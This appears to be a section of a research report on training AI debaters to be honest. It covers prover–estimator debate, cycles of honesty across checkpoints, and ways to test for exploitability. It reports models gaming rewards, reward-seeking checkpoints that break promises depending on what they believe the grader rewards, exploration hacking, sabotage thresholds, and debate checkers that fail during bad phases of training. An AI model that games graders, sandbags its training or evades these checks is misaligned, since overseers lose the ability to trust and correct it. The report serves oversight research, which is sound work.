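The reference policy matters even when the payoffs determine that debaters should be honest. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, studied small games with a range of equally good equilibria. When the reference started at one of these equilibria and was updated during training, the players settled close to it, with exploitability near zero. A fixed reference outside the range also influenced where they ended up, but left them with exploitability of 0.08 to 0.25. With step sizes taken from earlier work, some runs did not converge, and others reached near-equilibria scattered along the range.

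Truth with rebuttal and truth without it form such a range, and a KL penalty counteracts the drift between them that leads to forgetting. Suppose the reference model uses truth with rebuttal 30% of the time, truth without it 60% and a lie 10%. With α = 0.1 and the earlier payoffs, the penalised equilibrium is about 47%, 44% and 9%. The penalty keeps lying from dying out, which is part of why the debaters keep the ability to rebut, but it also means they never become fully honest.

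### Prover–estimator debate

Leader–follower training lets one player adapt almost completely before the other moves. The oversight game most closely linked to it is prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) designed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to deal with obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into many parts so that nobody can find the false one. For example, a debater might claim that a huge number is prime because none of a thousand ranges contains a factor of it. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but finding the range with the factor may be practically impossible.

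In the new protocol, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states how likely a yes is. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's last probability was too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims from those probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's last probability in the direction it named, and loses if the result goes the other way.
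4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover and estimator play a zero-sum game. When there are a thousand ranges that might contain a factor, the estimator can give each one a small probability of containing it. If the prover cannot find the factor either, it cannot show that any particular probability is wrong.

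The guarantees require arguments that are robust to small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most do is stable with ρ = 4. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest prover's eventual gain from exposing an error outweighs its earlier losses.

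The first theorem shows that if the prover knows the answers to all its subclaims and its argument is ρ-stable, honesty earns it at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average in a debate with d levels of subclaims, whatever the estimator does. It also shows that for any prover there is an estimator, with somewhat more computing power, that limits the prover's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. This second bound doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true claim but does not help a dishonest prover. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

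The second theorem concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. If suitable arguments exist for nearly all questions and both players are within ε/ρ^(d+1) of their best payoffs, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ε = 0.02, ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is more than 90% of the questions. However, both players must then be within 0.00008 of their best payoffs, in a game where the last round alone can move the payoff by up to 1. If payoffs varied by about 0.5 from debate to debate, measuring an average that precisely would take around 40 million debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful signal for improving the prover appears much sooner, after about ρ^d debates, or 64 in this example.

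### Updating the follower more often

Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several estimator updates for every prover update, so that the prover always learns from debates against an estimator close to its best response. Small changes in such an estimator hardly affect its own payoff and, in a zero-sum game, hardly affect the prover's either. The prover can therefore use ordinary gradient steps without predicting how the estimator will react. These steps improve its payoff against a best-responding opponent, an objective that stays fixed as the opponent changes. In games that are not zero-sum, predicting the reaction can matter a great deal, and doing so led the prover of Anil and colleagues to send only blanks.

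In the xy game, extra follower updates damp the cycling if the follower is penalized for large values of y. Suppose the follower controls y and has a penalty of λy²/2, so its best response is x/λ, while the leader has no penalty. With η = λ = 0.1 and one follower update per leader update, each lap ends at about 73% of its starting distance from the equilibrium. With 10 follower updates it ends at 37%, and with 100 at 3%. Without the penalty, extra follower updates only make the players circle faster, because the follower has no best response to settle at.

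The rotation returns if the estimator has not caught up with the prover. When the estimator overlooks a weakness, the prover's gradient leads the prover to it, the estimator eventually learns to correct it, and the prover moves on to the next. Extra updates against only the current prover can also make the estimator forget how to handle earlier ones. This is harmless if the estimator relearns before the prover can take advantage, so developers should keep updating it until it stops improving instead of using a fixed number of updates. Even then, it may have stopped at a poor local solution, with weaknesses of the kind provers exploited in Guan and Hou's experiments.

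### What the proofs assume

The table lists what each method's proof says about the latest strategy, and under which conditions.

| Method | Where the latest strategy goes | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent, fixed reference (Sokota and colleagues) | Penalised equilibrium | Exact payoffs, small enough steps |
| Regularised Nash dynamics (Perolat and colleagues) | Nash equilibrium | Players settle in every round |
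| *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* | Penalised equilibrium | Known preference model |
| *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* | Penalised equilibrium | A separate probability for every answer |
| *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* | Penalised equilibrium | Allows more general models |
| Prover–estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | No claim about learning | Describes play once equilibrium is reached |

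Most of these proofs do not cover neural networks, because changing the probability a network gives one answer also changes the probabilities of others. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that regularised methods do surprisingly well in large games even when they represent strategies in forms the original theory did not cover. Sampled rewards are a smaller obstacle, at least if the steps shrink relative to the penalty. The proof in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* is the closest to practice because it holds with high probability for models with shared parameters, but it covers only single answers compared by a fixed preference model, not multi-turn debates or a verifier that is also learning.

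The proof for prover–estimator debate shows that a suitable estimator exists and bounds its size, but it doesn't provide a usable way to train one. It constructs the estimator by gradient descent on how well the prover can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the true answers. Nobody can run that procedure, because it requires the true answers, so actual training has to find the estimator from the outcomes of debates.

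Limited exploration is the hardest problem for all these methods, because a learner gets no feedback on a strategy it never tries. Suppose a certain lie would beat the truth in 90% of debates, but the reference model produces it once in a billion attempts. With α = 0.03, the penalised equilibrium consists almost entirely of that lie. But if the debaters stayed near the reference, a run of a million debates would have only about a 0.2% chance of producing it at all. The debaters would appear to have converged to honesty while still being far from that equilibrium.

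## What the honesty of one checkpoint shows

Suppose a developer tests one checkpoint from a debate run and finds that it answers honestly on 95% of questions. This result is good evidence of how honestly the model will answer similar questions if its weights are frozen. It provides little evidence of how honestly the model will answer after further training, or when it faces an opponent or judge that adapts to it.

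### Three inferences from one test

If a checkpoint's weights stay frozen, cycling cannot change its test result. With 200 test questions, a score of 95% puts the true honesty rate between roughly 91% and 97%. The developer still has to make the test representative, which can be difficult.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two language models to say whether a program was correct. A verdict of "correct" always earned a reward, and a verdict of "buggy" earned a larger one if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. With the largest reward for finding bugs, the models ended up recognising 93% and 87% of buggy programs, but they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct. Both models would have scored highly on a test made up entirely of buggy programs.

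A model's answers may also depend on what it believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave them a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. An honesty test is therefore representative only if the model has similar beliefs about its grader during the test and in use, and this may matter more as training goes on.

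Further training can change honesty greatly even without an opponent. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a model on logic puzzles, where it had to say whether a conclusion followed from given rules. The model always earned a reward for saying that the conclusion followed. It earned a larger reward for saying that the conclusion did not follow, but only if it also gave a valid list of everything that did. They measured honesty as how often the model said that a conclusion did not follow when that was true.

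In four runs, an honest attempt initially earned 95% as much as a bluff on average. The model started 99% honest, fell to between 6% and 48%, and recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160, because its honest attempts succeeded more often with practice. When an honest attempt initially earned 93% as much, two runs looked alike through step 30, but only one recovered. Testing the model early or at the bottom of the dip would not have predicted where these runs ended.

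A model with frozen weights can still lose to an opponent trained against it, as KataGo did. A debater that states its answer before seeing its opponent's may stay just as honest against a new opponent. But the judge may accept the new opponent's lie if the debater cannot rebut it.

### How many checkpoints to test

Suppose a debater is 95% honest for 80% of training and 30% honest for the rest. Its average honesty rate is

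0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%.

The 82% figure is relevant if the developer deploys an equal mixture of all the checkpoints, but no single checkpoint is 82% honest. A checkpoint picked at random looks good with probability 0.8, so a developer who tests five picked independently has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of missing the bad phase. Testing 14 brings that chance below 5%.

Evenly spaced tests can do better. If the cycle lasts 10,000 steps and the bad phase is a single stretch of 2,000, testing every 2,000 steps cannot miss it, so five tests are enough. But testing every 10,000 steps always reaches the same point in the cycle, so it has an 80% chance of missing the bad phase however many tests the developer runs. If the developer tests every 9,900 steps, each test falls 100 steps earlier in the cycle than the last. The results can then be good 80 times in a row and bad the next 20, which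 would make a fast cycle look like a long period of stability followed by a collapse.

Training schedules make this kind of error likely. In the runs of Kirchner and colleagues, the helpful prover gained accuracy during most of each round and lost some of it towards the end. A developer who saved one checkpoint at the end of each round would see only the low points. Shifting each test by a random number of steps keeps the tests from always falling at the same point in a round, and testing one stretch of training at very short intervals can reveal fast cycles that the regular schedule would miss.

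If a developer releases the checkpoint with the best honesty score, that score tends to overstate the checkpoint's honesty. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all 82% honest and the developer tests each on 100 questions. Chance alone will lift the best score to about 89% on average. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes this bias.

If honesty cycles, the retest will confirm the high score, because the developer has picked a checkpoint from a good phase. In the example with two phases, there is a more than 99.9% chance that the best of five random checkpoints is 95% honest. Picking the best checkpoint is a sensible way to choose a model to freeze, but you can learn almost nothing about the rest of the run from its score. The most honest checkpoint may also come when its opponent is getting weaker. In the lying-and-checking game, lying was rarest when the checker was checking less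 and less.

### A test protocol

Four tests together can separate the main possibilities.

The developer should first measure honesty over time, using questions with known answers and letting the debaters choose their own answers. Each possible verdict should be right for some of the questions. Plotting the results shows whether honesty changes but not why. For example, the recovery in the logic-puzzle runs could look like half a cycle, but those runs had no opponent to cycle with.

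Kenton and colleagues ran matches between neighbouring checkpoints. The next test is to match every pair of checkpoints from the run and split the resulting cross-play matrix into its transitive and cyclic parts. In a prover–verifier game, the developer would match every prover with every verifier.

Noise can make the cyclic part look large. If n checkpoints are equally strong and differences between them are due only to chance, the cyclic part makes up on average (n − 2)/n of the squared margins. That is a third with three checkpoints and 90% with 20. *Debate to Deceive* (2026) attributes 87% of the differences among three debate strategies to the cyclic part, a share that independent noise would reach about 7% of the time. A developer can split the debates in half and compute the cyclic part of each half. A real loop should appear in both and run in the same direction.

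The developer should also test new critics on false answers from earlier in training. This requires saving false answers and the arguments for them from every stage of the run, and keeping them out of the critics' training data. The test also needs true answers, because a critic that objects to everything would catch every false answer.

If a late critic misses an old lie, the developer can tell it to check that claim and can reward it for a correct objection. A critic that then finds the flaw has kept the skill but stopped using it, which suggests rotation. A critic that still misses the flaw has probably forgotten how to find it. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, may provide further evidence. In the logic puzzles, a probe that Bottman and Oblomkov fitted before training could still separate true from false conclusions in models that had stopped reporting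 the difference.

The last test is to freeze the checkpoint and train a new opponent against it, as Anil and colleagues did with their verifier. This opponent's gain is a lower bound on the checkpoint's exploitability.

The table gives the results to expect in clear cases.

| Test | Rotation | Forgetting | Slow drift | Convergence to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over time | Rises and falls repeatedly | Long honest stretches, then sudden drops | Moves in one direction | Stays high |
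| Cross-play matrix | Large cyclic part that repeats in new debates | Late debaters lose to much older liars but tie with their neighbours | Small cyclic part | Late debaters tie with each other and beat older liars |
| Old lies against new critics | Different lies work at different points in the cycle | Lies that have been absent for a long time work again | Success changes gradually | Old lies keep failing |
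| New opponent against a frozen checkpoint | Gains a lot, with a strategy that depends on the phase | Gains a lot by rediscovering an old lie | Its gain changes gradually | Gains little, even after long training |

Real runs may combine these patterns. A run that has converged to dishonesty can also match the last column on every test except honesty over time. A developer therefore needs some questions with known answers, and has to assume that the model behaves similarly on questions whose answers are unknown.

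### What a new opponent can and cannot prove

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained opponents against frozen agents in games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. With neural networks, these opponents found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability.

In a small poker game, a nearly optimal player won an average of 0.72 per game against a weak agent, while an opponent trained to exploit that agent won about 2.2. A debater's good record against strong opponents is therefore poor evidence that nobody can exploit it.

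The trained opponents sometimes missed simple weaknesses. In a larger poker game, Timbers and colleagues tested a player that always calls, matching every bet. Their trained opponent found 69% of this player's exploitability, while an older method with hand-written poker rules found 99%. Against a player that moved at random, the trained opponent found 99% and the older method only 65%. A developer should therefore try several kinds of opponent and report the largest gain. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does this with three learning methods and still calls the result a lower bound.

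The new opponent's starting point also matters. The exploiters in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) started as copies of the model they were trained to beat, which simplified training. In debate, such a copy could already argue, but it might share the frozen model's blind spots. A second opponent trained from the original pretrained model would be a useful check. The developer could also plant a known weakness in a copy of the debater to see whether either opponent finds it.

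Timbers and colleagues point out that the amount of training an opponent needs is also informative. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, but its weakness is much harder to find. A debater's developer could report both how often the new opponent wins and how many debates it needed to reach that win rate.

Repeating the test on several checkpoints shows whether exploitability is falling. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker and found that trained opponents gained less against later checkpoints. If the gains fell and then rose, the run would probably be cycling or forgetting.

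Replaying saved lies cannot substitute for this test, because an old attack may work again after a small change. After KataGo trained on positions from the attack described earlier, the original attacker lost all 50 games in one test. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the attacker then trained further and won 47% of its games against the same version of KataGo, even though KataGo searched far more positions per move than in the 50 games. The attacker still exploited the same weakness, but in a slightly different way.

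### The convergence claim in the 2025 safety case

These tests are directly relevant to the safety case of Buhl and colleagues, whose first key claim is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. This claim has three parts: efficient models that play such an equilibrium exist, training has settled at a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is approximately global.

They would rely on a proof about the debate protocol to show that suitable models exist. They propose two signs that training has settled: diminishing returns from further training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable. Neither rules out a cycle, since the win rate in self-play can stay level while both debaters keep changing. Measuring returns against a fixed set of old and new opponents would be more informative.

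A reader of the forum version, which UK AISI had posted, raised the related objection that developers would never know when debaters had become good enough, because the reader expected their Elo ratings to keep rising with more training. If so, developers could not wait for the ratings to level off and would need to decide in advance how small an opponent's possible gain must be.

The evidence that the equilibrium is global is weaker still. Buhl and colleagues note that algorithms can solve small leader–follower games efficiently, but that debate is not a game of this kind. They think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. They call this view "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for supporting evidence blank. They also mention poor local solutions and models that manipulate their own training,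 but they do not mention cycling.

One of their proposed checks for exploration hacking would also help detect cycling. They suggest training the second debater, Bob, further while the first, Alice, stays fixed. If Alice's reward does not fall much, she was probably not holding back. This is the new-opponent test applied to Alice. The developer would also have to train Alice against a fixed Bob to support a claim of equilibrium. Both tests assume that the debater in training is trying to win, and a model that holds back in ordinary training might also hold back in these tests.

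### When training continues during deployment

Buhl and colleagues want training to continue during deployment because new kinds of questions could otherwise make the model less honest. In their proposal, each answer or action becomes the subject of a debate, and the developer retrains the models at regular intervals. This could keep the error rate low if training had already reached a stable equilibrium. But if the deployed checkpoint came from a good phase of a cycle, continued training would let the cycle resume.

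Deployment may even make the critic forget how to catch errors. In the earlier example where checking was free, more than 12.5% of the claims had to be lies for the checker to keep enough of its skill. At that threshold, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time would give its critic too little practice. The real threshold could be much lower, but the critic would still see fewer errors as the agent's behavior improved.

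A cycle would also undermine the claim that occasional errors are tolerable. Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotaging a research project would take some number of bad actions, and that an agent with a low error rate is unlikely to take that many before the system resets. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions between resets, sabotage requires 30 bad ones, and the average error rate is 5%. If each action is independently bad with that probability, the chance of 30 or more bad actions is below one in a million.

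But the same 5% average could come from an error rate that is 1% for 90% of the time and 41% for the rest. During a bad phase, the agent would take about 82 bad actions between resets, so about one period in ten would contain enough bad actions for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues' proposed calculation allows for uncertainty about the error rate, so it could include such phases, but only if the developer knew about them.

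Repeated checks by one model have the same weakness. The safety case includes a separate checker that debates each finished research paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing ten independent debates is about one in ten million. If the checker is in a bad phase and the false paper has a 90% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing all ten is about 35%. Running more debates with the same checkpoint cannot reveal that the checkpoint is in a bad phase.

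One compromise is to train a copy in the background and deploy its new weights only after they pass the full set of tests. This prevents an untested phase of a cycle from reaching users, but it delays corrections when new kinds of questions appear. It also takes a lot of compute, because every update requires training new opponents.

### Reading success from the prover's payoff

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a developer using prover–estimator debate can tell whether training has succeeded by looking at the prover's expected payoff, which requires no answer key.

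The idea follows from the protocol's two guarantees. With d levels of subclaims and stability ρ, a prover that always answers correctly and makes stable arguments can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against a nearly best-responding estimator, no prover can earn much more than its accuracy times that amount. Rearranging the second guarantee gives

accuracy ≥ ρ^(d+1) × (payoff − slack),

where the slack covers the estimator's remaining errors. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the full honest payoff is 1/256, or about 0.0039. If the developer measures 0.0037 and the slack is 0.00016, the prover must be right on at least 91% of questions.

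This inference holds only if the estimator is close to its best response. If the prover is right only half the time, a good estimator would keep its average payoff to about 0.002. But if the prover can exploit a weakness in the estimator to gain an extra 1 in one debate out of 500, its average rises by 0.002 and looks the same as an honest prover's. A payoff far above 0.0039 is also a warning, because the prover can earn that much only if the estimator plays badly.

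The other assumptions are that the prover knows the answers to its subclaims and has a stable way to argue for its conclusion, and that the human judgements in the last round are sound. If the prover has no stable way to argue, its payoff can be low even when its answers are correct. A low payoff therefore shows that training has not succeeded on these questions, but not that the prover is dishonest.

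The developer should measure the payoff with both models frozen. In a zero-sum game between low-regret learners, the average payoff over a long run approaches the value of the game even if the players keep cycling, so a payoff averaged over training could match that value even though neither player had settled. If individual payoffs vary by about 0.5, the developer needs around a million debates to reliably tell 0.0039 from 0.002. The developer would also have to train a new estimator against the frozen prover, because they cannot tell from the payoff alone whether the existing estimator has missed something.
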